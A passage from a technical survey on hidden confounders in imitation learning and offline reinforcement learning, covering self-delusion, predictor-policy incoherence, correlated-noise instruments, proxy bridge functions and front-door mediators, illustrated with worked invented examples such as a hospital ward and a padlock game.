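Some models learn from logs that include the final score, and users then give them a high score and have them generate the actions that go with it. Ortega and colleagues warn that this can cause the same error, because the user chooses the score but the model treats it as an observation. Suppose drivers finish a trip in 20 minutes on dry roads and 40 minutes on icy ones, and the log doesn't record the ice. A model asked for a 20-minute trip will act as though the road were dry.

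Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a related fault that needs no hidden fact about the world. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to win, so among all winners

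P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model asked to win therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because if it started with a diamond, the model, still asked to win, would always choose the other two correctly. Its first choice reflects how badly the recorded players would have continued. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

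Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes the fault. After a diamond it now always wins, and after a heart it still wins half the time, so each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, raising the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes try every action in every situation. In noughts and crosses, two rounds raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent (a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5). Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theorem guarantees a decrease only in the limit.

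### Training with an expert who answers

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme that uses two kinds of error signal. It begins by drawing a hidden fact, such as the location of the prize, and telling the expert but not the learner. Then it repeats these steps:

1. The learner predicts the expert's next action, samples an action of its own from that prediction and carries it out.
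2. The expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action is not the one that happened.
3. The environment responds to the learner's action. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that response, which is the factual signal.

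The learner's memory contains only its own actions, which it chose without access to the hidden fact. Training therefore does not teach it to treat those actions as evidence of that fact, and its predictions converge to those that treat past actions as interventions.

The scheme needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and, as in DAgger, can respond to situations the learner has created. Ortega and colleagues stress that the two methods have different purposes. DAgger corrects for distribution shift, and its advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone's predictions improve. With a hidden fact, even a perfect predictor with unlimited data would treat its own actions as evidence about that fact.

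Recordings can't replace the expert in this scheme. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the learner opens box 2, the recording doesn't include what happens next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't solve this, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

### Learning the context by practising

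Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with practice in the environment. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode and affects how the environment responds. Their method trains two networks:

- An inference network learns to estimate the hidden fact from the learner's own practice runs. The learner doesn't know the fact when it acts, so its actions contain no clue to it, and the network has to rely on how the environment responds.
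- A policy network learns by behavioural cloning. For each expert recording, the inference network estimates the hidden fact, and the policy learns what the expert did given that estimate.

Once deployed, the learner alternates between updating its estimate and acting on it. On the five-armed machine, it closely matched the correct intervening policy, while an ordinary clone with a memory matched the deluded policy.

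Vuorio and colleagues also tested three simulated control tasks. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped, and only the expert knew whether they were. The method clearly beat the ordinary clone in all three tasks. It matched DAgger in two and came close in the third, where an ant-like robot had to run to a goal that only the expert could see. GAIL, which should also work in theory, beat the ordinary clone only on the lander. These tests were favourable in some ways, because the expert data were unlimited and the environments were noisy enough to make the expert's actions the easier clue to the hidden context. The method also doesn't help in situations the recordings don't cover.

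Swamy and colleagues explain why it helps to train on the learner's own runs. They show that methods that do this can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the learner's history eventually reveals the context and early mistakes are recoverable. For cloning, the bound on the average gap adds up the errors from the whole episode, including early ones, and they prove that the gap is that large in some problems. In two simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, adding the last five steps of history to the input caused a sharp drop in a clone's reward but not in DAgger's.

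Swamy and colleagues go further and say that preventing the problem requires interaction with the environment, so they are sceptical of the offline repairs for copycat behaviour. This seems too strong as a general claim. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and each contains every action in every situation infinitely often. One could then learn how the environment responds in each recording without interacting with it. No real dataset comes close to this, so Swamy and colleagues' advice is probably sound in practice.

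### Noise that the expert didn't choose

Sometimes the expert does not know about the hidden influence either. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day. A gust moves the aircraft and also disturbs its next recorded heading, so position and heading are correlated for a reason unrelated to the pilot's decisions.

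Here is a small invented example. Positions are in metres to the right of the line, and positive headings turn right. The pilot always corrects by half the distance, so at 2 metres the intended heading is −1. Each gust shifts both the position and the recorded heading by 1:

| Earlier position | Gust | Position now | Intended heading | Recorded heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
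| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If the rows are equally common, the average recorded heading is 0 at every current position. A clone would never correct its course.

The remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects the input but is independent of the noise and has no other influence on the action. The earlier position qualifies, because the gust came afterwards. In the two rows where it was 1, the average position now is 1 and the average heading is −0.5. In the other two rows, the averages are −1 and 0.5. The gusts cancel within each group, and what remains is the pilot's rule of −0.5 per metre. In general, the method looks for a policy π whose errors average zero for every earlier state:

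E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0

This requires the noise to be added to the expert's action and to fade quickly. If the noise lasts longer, the instrument has to come from further back in time, where it predicts the present state less well, and the guarantee weakens.

Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for this. DoubIL uses a simulator to generate new current states from the earlier ones, which breaks their link with the recorded gusts, and then clones the expert's actions from the new states. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains an adversary to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state and adjusts the policy until the adversary can't. Both beat behavioural cloning on a lunar lander and two simulated running robots, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert on the robots. These tests used the kind of noise the theory assumes. With real recordings, if a policy trained with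 an instrument differs greatly from an ordinary clone despite plenty of data, correlated noise is a likely reason.

### Combining the two problems

The airline example from Shao and colleagues contains both kinds of hidden variable: the season, which the staff knew, and the operating costs, which they didn't. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is additive and that noise terms k steps apart are independent. Their algorithm, DML-IL, uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument. It learns to generate plausible continuations of that history and trains a policy on them that takes the whole history as input. For a task of T steps, the gap to the expert's total reward is at most

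T² × (cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the algorithm's remaining error, ν grows as the instrument gets weaker, c depends on the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's extra knowledge cannot be inferred from the history.

In a simulated version of the airline problem, with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closest to the expert. ResiduIL removed the noise but couldn't infer the season. Ordinary cloning, with or without history, did little better than random actions. When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL lost most of its advantage over ResiduIL. Results on three simulated robots were similar. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same framework and treats both Vuorio and colleagues' setting and the unobserved contexts of Swamy and colleagues as special cases. It allows the context to change during an episode and gives a bound for Vuorio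 and colleagues' setting, which had none.

But the unification leaves out the correction for self-delusion. DML-IL is designed to estimate the average expert action given the history, which in the recordings includes the expert's own past actions. Without noise, this is the conditioning rule that fails on the five-armed machine. Shao and colleagues didn't compare DML-IL with a policy that treats its past actions as interventions, so their experiments don't show how much the omission matters.

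### Language models

A similar problem arises in language models, because each word a model generates becomes part of its input for the next. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so in human text the name is good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. The model may then continue as though its guess were established. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers after a customer has twice corrected the order to tacos.

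Both examples are illustrations, and neither paper measured self-delusion in a large language model. The mathematics applies to any model that imitates human text perfectly and samples from its own predictions, but Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals most of what the human writers knew. A model might also repeat a false statement for other reasons, such as a tendency to stay consistent.

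Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model wasn't given the five changing settings. It learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches, and it predicted that the lock would also open after its own guesses.

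Douglas and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own attempts, labelled with whether the lock had opened. This mostly corrected how often the model expected its guesses to succeed, and did little to improve the guesses. The KL divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true one (0 means that they agree) fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random attempts opened 0.05%, so the expert data were still very useful.

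They also prove that this kind of retraining removes the delusion. In the game with two boxes, a model that chooses at random finds the prize half the time, so a model retrained on those attempts learns the correct probability of 1/2. Unlike Ortega and colleagues' scheme, this needs no expert, but it does need real outcomes, with the hidden fact redrawn for each attempt. Text that a model generates without feedback doesn't provide these outcomes, and Ortega and colleagues warn that adding it to the training data would only confirm the model's delusions.

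Developers commonly train assistants on their own outputs, for instance with rewards learned from people's preferences. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this works partly because it reduces self-delusion, though they left tests on full-scale language models to future work. Their explanation is plausible where the feedback depends on whether an answer was true, and less plausible where people reward a confident guess they can't check.

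## How an unrecorded cause distorts a value estimate

A hidden confounder can make the better treatment look worse, as in the clinic where the learner couldn't see patients' ages. Here is another example, with invented figures. Half the patients on a ward are severely ill. The doctors can tell which ones, but nobody records it. They treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The treatment helps both groups, raising survival from 0.40 to 0.60 in severe cases and from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild ones. With 2,000 patients, the numbers are:

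| | Treated | Of whom survived | Not treated | Of whom survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 635 | 1,000 | 850 |

The log contains only the bottom row, so survival appears to be 0.635 with treatment and 0.85 without it. But if the doctors treated everybody, or nobody, half of those patients would be severe cases and half mild ones:

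P(survival | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

P(survival | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65

A learner that relies on the log will treat no one. It estimates that 85% of patients will survive under this policy, but only 65% will. The doctors achieved 74%, and even a clone that ignores the results and treats a random half of the patients would achieve 71%.

More data doesn't remove the bias. The true advantage of not treating is −0.125. With 2,000 patients, the estimated advantage is 0.215, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. With 200,000 patients, the margin shrinks to 0.004, but the estimate is still 0.215.

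Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case, in which doctors treat most aggressively when they sense a serious underlying condition. They write the general problem as two averages, where R is the reward, s the recorded state, a the action and u the hidden variable:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

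Only the last factor differs. On the ward, 90% of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 50% of all patients.

Nobody can detect the mistake from the log either. Another ward could produce an identical log even though severity makes no difference there, the doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and the treatment really does reduce survival from 0.85 to 0.635. In that ward, the right decision is not to treat. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, construct a similar pair of "worlds" that produce identical data but have different best actions. Choosing between them requires information from outside the log.

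### The confounded decision process

Most treatments involve a series of decisions. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a confounded version by adding a hidden variable Uₜ at each step t:

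- action: Xₜ = f_X(Sₜ, Uₜ)
- reward: Yₜ = f_Y(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)
- next state: Sₜ₊₁ = f_S(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)

The log contains the states S, the actions X and the rewards Y, but not U. When the learner acts, its own policy, which uses only Sₜ, replaces the first line. The other two lines stay the same.

U distorts the value estimate in this way only if it affects the action and also affects the reward, the next state, or both. If it affects only the action, it just adds randomness to the doctors' choices, as a coin toss would. If it affects only the reward and the next state, and takes a fresh value at each step, it is ordinary random noise.

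Definitions of confounding vary. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, let the hidden variable affect the next state but not the reward, because engineers often calculate the reward from recorded measurements such as vital signs. It also matters how long the hidden variable lasts. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, contrasts two cases. A central bank responds to oil shocks, which may be independent from one quarter to the next, whereas a doctor sees a patient whose unrecorded social circumstances are the same at every visit.

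### Where the error enters

There are two standard ways to estimate a policy's value from a log. One is importance weighting, which counts a recorded episode more heavily if the new policy would have been more likely to choose its actions. Each episode's total reward is multiplied by

π(a₁)/π_b(a₁) × π(a₂)/π_b(a₂) × … × π(a_T)/π_b(a_T)

where π is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy, each given what the log contains up to that point. The estimate is the average over all episodes.

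The ward has one decision per patient. Under the policy "always treat", π is 1 for treatment, and the doctors treated half of all patients, so each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The estimate is 635 × 2 / 2,000 = 0.635, the same wrong answer as before. The right weights are 1/0.9 for a severe case and 1/0.1 for a mild one:

(540/0.9 + 95/0.1) / 2,000 = (600 + 950) / 2,000 = 0.775

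The figure of 0.5 is an accurate estimate of how often the doctors treated patients overall. Bruns-Smith proves that the log gives the right overall action probabilities whenever the hidden variable is drawn independently at each step. Checking the estimated behaviour policy against new records would therefore not expose the problem.

The other approach uses the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Ignoring any discount for later rewards,

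Q(s, a) = E[r + V(s′) | s, do(a)]

where V(s′) is the reward the policy would collect from the next state onwards. Fitted Q-evaluation, a common method, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it averages r + V(s′) over the logged cases in which someone took action a in state s. That is an average given a, when the equation calls for one given do(a).

Bruns-Smith shows exactly what is missing. To get the right average, one would have to multiply each logged case by

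π_b(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u)

For the ward's treated patients, this weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 in severe cases and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in mild ones. Applying it to the 1,000 treated patients gives (300 + 475)/1,000 = 0.775. The learner can't calculate the weight because u is not in the data, and a larger neural network would only fit the wrong average more closely.

### How the error builds up

Even mild confounding can matter in a long task. Kausik and colleagues prove this with two worlds that produce the same log. In a simplified version, action 1 earns 1 point if a hidden condition holds at that moment and nothing otherwise. Action 2 earns 1 point half the time, whether or not the condition holds.

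| | Condition holds | Experts take action 1 when it holds | Experts take action 1 when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 40% of the time | 60% | 40% |
| World B | 60% of the time | 40% | 60% |

In both worlds, the experts take action 1 at 48% of steps and earn a point half the times they take it. But a policy that always takes action 1 earns 40 points in 100 steps in world A and 60 in world B. Any estimate based on the log must be wrong by at least 10 points in at least one world. The gap between the policy's values in the two worlds grows in proportion to the number of steps, H.

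Fitted Q-evaluation can do worse than that, because an error about the next state affects all the reward still to come. If confounding distorts each step by a small fraction ε, and a step earns at most 1 point, the errors can add up to roughly

ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

Kausik and colleagues prove an upper limit of this order for hidden variables that take a fresh value at each step.

A hidden variable that lasts for the whole episode is harder to deal with. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. In medical terms, suppose half the patients have a good prognosis and will survive, and half have a poor one and will die, whatever the doctors do. The doctors can tell which is which and are more likely to treat those with a good prognosis.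 The true value of always treating is 0.5. Even with unlimited data, importance weighting gives the survival rate of patients who happened to receive treatment every time:

| Chance of treatment at each decision (good / poor prognosis) | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.90 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

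In the top row, each treatment multiplies the odds that the patient had a good prognosis by 55/45. The imbalance therefore grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so a preference that hardly matters in one decision becomes decisive over 20. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if a hidden variable can affect every decision, one can almost always question the estimate.

An unrecorded cause distorts the estimates less if it affects only one decision. If the doctors use the prognosis for the first decision and ignore it afterwards, the estimates stay at 0.55 and 0.90 however long the treatment lasts. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is realistic for some cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses may influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The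 assumption is strong, since the same doctors may keep noticing things that nobody records, but it yields useful bounds on a policy's value.

They measure the strength of confounding with a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which limits how much the hidden variable can change the odds of an action. Doctors who treat one group 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time have odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so Γ is 81. Bruns-Smith and Kausik et al. instead compare each group's odds with the overall odds, which gives Γ = 9 for the same doctors, so values of Γ from different papers may not be comparable.

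A lasting hidden variable can distort the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation even if it didn't influence the recorded actions. The method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, but earlier states may also contain information about the hidden variable. Kausik and colleagues construct a case where the true value grows in proportion to H but the estimate grows only logarithmically. Bruns-Smith points out that importance weighting avoids this problem when the recorded actions didn't depend on the hidden variable.

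It can also help if the hidden variable never changes during an episode, because long episodes may then fall into recognisable groups. Kausik and colleagues sort episodes by how their states change, estimate the policy's value in each group and take a weighted average. In a sepsis simulator that concealed which patients had diabetes, this estimate was clearly better than one that ignored the hidden variable. The method requires groups that behave differently enough to tell apart.

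### Why pessimism is not a cure

Conservative learners, such as the one Gupta and colleagues used, keep their value estimates low for actions that are rare in the log. This approach, called pessimism, deals with poor coverage of actions. Conservative Q-learning is one of the best-known methods.

Suppose the doctors had chosen patients for treatment by lottery, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A log of 2,000 patients would include about two who received it. If both survived, the treatment would appear to work every time, and a cautious learner would be right to lower that estimate. More data would also solve the problem, because selection did not depend on severity.

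On the original ward, the doctors treated 1,000 patients and left 1,000 untreated. Neither action is rare, so a penalty for rarity lowers both estimates equally, and not treating still has the higher estimate. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) call the two problems "orthogonal" in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*.

Pace and colleagues make the same distinction. They divide the uncertainty about a value into three parts: randomness in the outcomes, limited data, and differences between possible environments that fit the log equally well. They call the last part delphic uncertainty. In a sepsis simulator, it increased with the strength of the confounding and didn't shrink as they added data. Their method trains several models that fit the log but have different assumptions about the hidden variable, then lowers the estimated value of actions for which the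 models give different values.

They tested it on records of over 33,000 stays in intensive care, where the policy decides when to give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They removed up to 14 variables from the training data, including age, weight and diagnoses, and used the full records to estimate how well the learned policies would do:

| Method | Nothing removed | Age removed | All 14 removed |
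|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 65.4 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 68.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| With the penalty for delphic uncertainty | 67.6 | 66.5 | 62.2 |

Conservative Q-learning had a clear lead over cloning with the full data, but not when age or all 14 variables were removed. It kept a lead when the missing variable had less influence on the doctors' decisions, as surgical status did (67.4 against 64.3). Some of the drop in its score must come from having less information to act on, which hurts every method. But the method in the bottom row had the same information and lost less, so confounding probably explains part of the drop. The scores are also uncertain, because the evaluation can correct for the 14 removed variables but not for anything the hospital never recorded.

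Juliani and colleagues tested conservative values in another way, on 18 simulated control tasks. The robots in the log had all their sensors, but the learner lacked one or more readings, such as the angle of a joint. It practised in the simulator and got extra reward for reaching states estimated from the log to be valuable. When the estimates came from conservative Q-learning, its score averaged 0.85 times that of the same learner without extra reward, and was lower in 12 of the 18 tasks. The average rose to 1.29 times with estimates that allowed for confounding.

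So using the conservative values was usually worse than using no log. This is an indirect test, because the learner used the values only as hints. A learner with a memory had the highest average of any method, 1.93, but its median was only 0.89. Its average was high mostly because of a few tasks, including two where it scored about nine times the baseline. In those few tasks, it could apparently work out the missing readings from earlier ones.

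Li and colleagues report a much larger effect in Atari games. In Pong, their demonstrator tends to aim for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. If the opponent is hidden from the learner, the learner overestimates the value of shots to the centre. They tested 12 games with parts of the screen hidden, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Across these games, a standard deep Q-network scored 0.10 when it learned from the demonstrator's games and 0.13 when it learned by playing. A version that assumes the worst about actions the demonstrator didn't take scored 1.04.

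Confounding may not account for the whole contrast. Training stopped after a million steps, but the network that learned by playing usually began to improve only after three million. Unlike the standard networks, the successful version is also conservative. It gives low values to actions the demonstrator seldom took, so it guards against poor coverage as well as confounding, and the comparison can't separate the two benefits.

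A learner may well need to deal with both confounding and limited data. Liao and colleagues first correct for confounding, using recorded variables such as proxies that carry noisy information about the hidden variable. They then apply pessimism to the uncertainty that remains because the data are limited.

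## Recovering the true value with proxies, instruments and mediators

The ward's log was consistent with two opposite conclusions about the treatment, so no analysis of that log alone could show which was right. Recovering the true value requires recording an extra variable and knowing how it fits into the causal diagram. The variable can be a proxy for the hidden confounder, an instrument (which affects the outcome only by shifting the action) or a mediator (through which the action has its effect).

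### Two noisy readings of severity

On the ward, survival would be 0.775 if the doctors treated everybody and 0.65 if they treated nobody, but the log suggests 0.635 and 0.85. Suppose the log also contains two readings of each patient's severity, one from a nurse and one from a laboratory test. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. These are the 1,000 treated patients:

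| Nurse's reading | Patients | Test reads "severe" | Test reads "mild" | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 740 | 580 | 160 | 451 |
| Mild | 260 | 160 | 100 | 184 |

Treating the readings as if they were the severity itself still favours the wrong policy. Calculating survival for each combination of readings and averaging over all the patients on the ward gives 0.688 for treating everybody and 0.774 for treating nobody. Among all patients with two "mild" readings, 6% are severe cases, but among the treated ones 36% are, because the doctors could tell which cases were severe. With only one reading, the estimate for treating everybody is even worse, at 0.659. The template algorithm in da Costa Cunha and colleagues' survey has this weakness as printed, because it averages over a proxy as if the proxy were the confounder.

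The proxy method instead looks for a function h of the test reading whose average matches survival in both of the nurse's groups:

580 × h(severe) + 160 × h(mild) = 451

160 × h(severe) + 100 × h(mild) = 184

The solution is h(severe) = 0.483 and h(mild) = 1.067. Each test reading occurs in half of the ward's patients, so the average of h over the whole ward is (0.483 + 1.067) / 2 = 0.775, the true value. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.233 and 1.067, which average 0.65.

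This works because the nurse's reading only sorts the treated patients into two mixtures, one with 97% severe cases and the other with 69%. If h has the right average in two different mixtures of the same two kinds of patient, it must have the right average for each kind. Its averages are 0.8 × 0.483 + 0.2 × 1.067 = 0.60 for severe cases and 0.2 × 0.483 + 0.8 × 1.067 = 0.95 for mild ones, and both are correct. Its average is therefore also right for the whole ward, where half the cases are severe and half are mild.

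The value of h can exceed 1 because h is not a probability of survival. A fifth of the mild cases have a "severe" reading, for which h is only 0.483, so h must be about 1.07 for the others to bring the average up to 0.95.

Statisticians call h a bridge function. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) sets out the conditions that the two readings must meet. Once severity is fixed, the nurse's reading may be connected with survival only through the treatment, though doctors may use it to decide whom to treat. The test reading may be connected with survival but not with the treatment. The nurse's reading can also be used to weight the survivors, much as in importance weighting. On the ward, the weights are −1.85 for a "severe" reading and 12.96 for a "mild" one, and (184 × 12.96 − 451 × 1.85) / 2,000 is again 0.775. Combining these weights with the bridge function can make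 the estimate as precise as the data allow in large samples.

Weak proxies make the solution unstable. Suppose that, by chance, five more patients survived in the nurse's "severe" group and five fewer in the "mild" group. The estimate would drop from 0.775 to 0.738 if the nurse's readings were right 80% of the time, but to 0.553 if they were right 55% of the time. At 55%, the two equations are nearly the same, and at 50% they are the same and have no unique solution. A proxy also needs at least as many values as the confounder, so a reading with two values can't correct for three levels of severity.

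Shared mistakes are harder to notice. If the test result had been copied from the nurse's reading, h would be the survival rate for each reading, and the estimate would go back to 0.659. Complete copying would show in the log because the two would always agree. But if the nurse and the test tended to misjudge the same patients, the log would look as though both readings were slightly more accurate.

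### Using past and future observations as proxies

For a single decision, someone must have chosen to record two proxies. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) showed that the log of a sequence of decisions may already contain them. It builds on a result for single decisions by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018). Its model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes over time and produces a noisy observation at every step. The doctors whose decisions were logged know the hidden state, but the new policy can use only the observations.

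Yesterday's observation and today's are then two readings of today's hidden state. Given that state, they are independent. For each action, Tennenholtz and colleagues form a matrix of the probabilities

P(observation now | action now, previous observation)

and invert it, which does the same job as solving the ward's two equations. They repeat this at every step and add up the results over all possible histories. The method needs one observation from before the first decision, as many possible observations as hidden states, and matrices that can be inverted. With two possible observations, the last condition means that the previous observation must help predict the current one, whichever action the doctor took.

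A hidden state that is drawn independently at each step violates this condition, because the past contains no information about it. Ordinary estimates, by contrast, have the largest errors when the hidden variable persists over time.

The matrices can be very large, and estimating their inverses takes a lot of data. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also give a version that separates what is fully recorded in the log, such as the patient's medical state, from a smaller hidden part that has its own noisy signals. In their simulated clinic, the hidden part is the doctor's mood and how well the patient looks to the doctor. They suggest that software could extract signals of both from the doctor's notes.

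Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this version on ten million simulated histories of four steps each. In a typical environment, its estimate stayed the same however strong they made the confounding, while the error of importance weighting grew. Once the confounding passed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, importance weighting wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctors' own. They also searched for environments where their method would have no clear advantage. In one, its estimates became erratic under strong confounding because the matrices were nearly impossible to invert. In another, importance weighting happened to have no bias. The test also used about 300 times as many histories as Pace and colleagues had intensive-care stays.

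Bennett and Kallus extended the method to continuous observations but found that its formula treats the steps as if they came from unrelated histories. With 1,000 recorded histories, a direct estimate for the third step would therefore average over a billion combinations. Their own approach, proximal reinforcement learning, replaces the recorded decisions, one at a time, with those of the new policy. Each replacement is a one-step proxy problem with its own bridge functions, and the final estimate averages over the histories as they were recorded. The approach also provides confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. Bennett and Kallus report that it worked as the theory predicts in a toy problem and a sepsis simulator.

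The motivating example is a school where teachers choose each pupil's curriculum partly by personality, which nobody records. Test results from different terms could serve as the proxies. But if, for example, a bad night's sleep affected two of the tests, the errors in those tests would no longer be independent.

### Instruments that shift the decision

An instrument requires no information about the hidden confounder. Here the aim is to learn how an action affects the outcome, whereas the instruments for noisy demonstrations corrected errors in the recorded actions.

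Suppose the ward's pharmacy closes early on every other day, and the doctors treat fewer patients on those days. Patients are equally ill on both kinds of day, and the closing time affects them only through the treatment. The log contains only the last two rows of this table:

| | Pharmacy open | Pharmacy closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases treated | 95% | 85% |
| Mild cases treated | 15% | 5% |
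| All patients treated | 55% | 45% |
| All patients surviving | 74.875% | 73.625% |

Treating an extra 10% of patients raised survival by 1.25 percentage points, so the benefit per treated patient is 0.0125 / 0.10 = 0.125. This is the true average benefit, whereas the estimate from the log without the pharmacy's hours was −0.215.

The estimated benefit depends on whose treatment the pharmacy affected. If the doctors had treated all severe cases on open days, 80% of them on closed days, and 10% of mild cases on both, the treatment rates in the log would still be 55% and 45%. But the estimated benefit would be 0.20, which is the benefit for severe cases only.

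Even in the first case, only the estimated difference between the two policies is correct. Extending the trend from treating 45% and 55% of patients to treating nobody and everybody gives survival rates of 0.68 and 0.805, but the true rates are 0.65 and 0.775. Both estimates are too high because the doctors chose the patients who would benefit most from treatment. Liao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the hidden variable can raise or lower the reward but can't change how much an action helps. The ward doesn't satisfy that assumption, and many real treatments probably don't either.

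With more complicated data, one looks for a function h(s, a) whose errors average zero for every state s and every value z of the instrument. Liao and colleagues find it by setting two functions against each other:

min over h, max over θ: E[(r − h(s, a)) × θ(s, z) − θ(s, z)² / 2]

Optimizing θ finds values of the instrument at which the errors don't cancel, and h is adjusted until no such values remain. The squared term stops θ from growing without limit.

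For a series of decisions, Liao and colleagues need an instrument at every step. They estimate the next state in the same way as the reward, which gives only the average next state, but a policy's value usually depends on the full distribution of possible next states. They therefore assume that the next state is normally distributed around that average with known variance.

A weak instrument needs a lot of data. With 2,000 patients, the 95% margin of error on the ward's 0.125 would be about 0.4, which is too large to tell whether the treatment helps. With 200,000 patients, it would be about 0.04.

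### Mediators between the action and the outcome

The mediator route, also called the front-door route, needs a record of what happens between the decision and the result. Suppose "treated" in the ward's log means that a doctor ordered a drug, and a barcode scanner records who received it. Of the patients with an order, 90% received the drug, and so did 10% of those without one, because of mix-ups that had nothing to do with severity. These survival rates are consistent with the ward's totals:

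| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordered it | 0.658 | 0.427 |
| Doctor did not order it | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.791 | 0.634 |

Among patients with an order, those who received the drug and those who didn't were equally ill, so comparing them is fair. The same is true of patients without an order. Each row describes half of the ward's patients, so averaging the rows restores the right mixture of severe and mild cases. Ordering the drug for everybody would then give

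0.9 × 0.791 + 0.1 × 0.634 = 0.775

and ordering it for nobody would give 0.65. In general, with m for the mediator,

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) × Σ_a′ P(Y | m, a′) × P(a′)

The method fails if the order has any effect that bypasses the drug, for instance because nurses watch patients with an order more closely. It also fails if nurses take more care to deliver the drug to the sickest patients, since severity then influences the mediator directly. In a series of decisions, the mediator must carry the action's whole effect on the next state as well as on the reward.

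The formula needs each value of the mediator to occur with each action. The ward's mix-ups help meet this requirement, because without them nobody would be in the "did not order, received" cell. The action must also have no effect except through the mediator. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that the action must fully determine the mediator, which is too strong because each action would then occur with only one value of the mediator.

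Liao and colleagues also cover a case where hidden variables influence the mediator. They use instruments to learn how the mediator and the action affect the reward, and proxies to learn how the action affects the mediator.

### When the log records the wrong action

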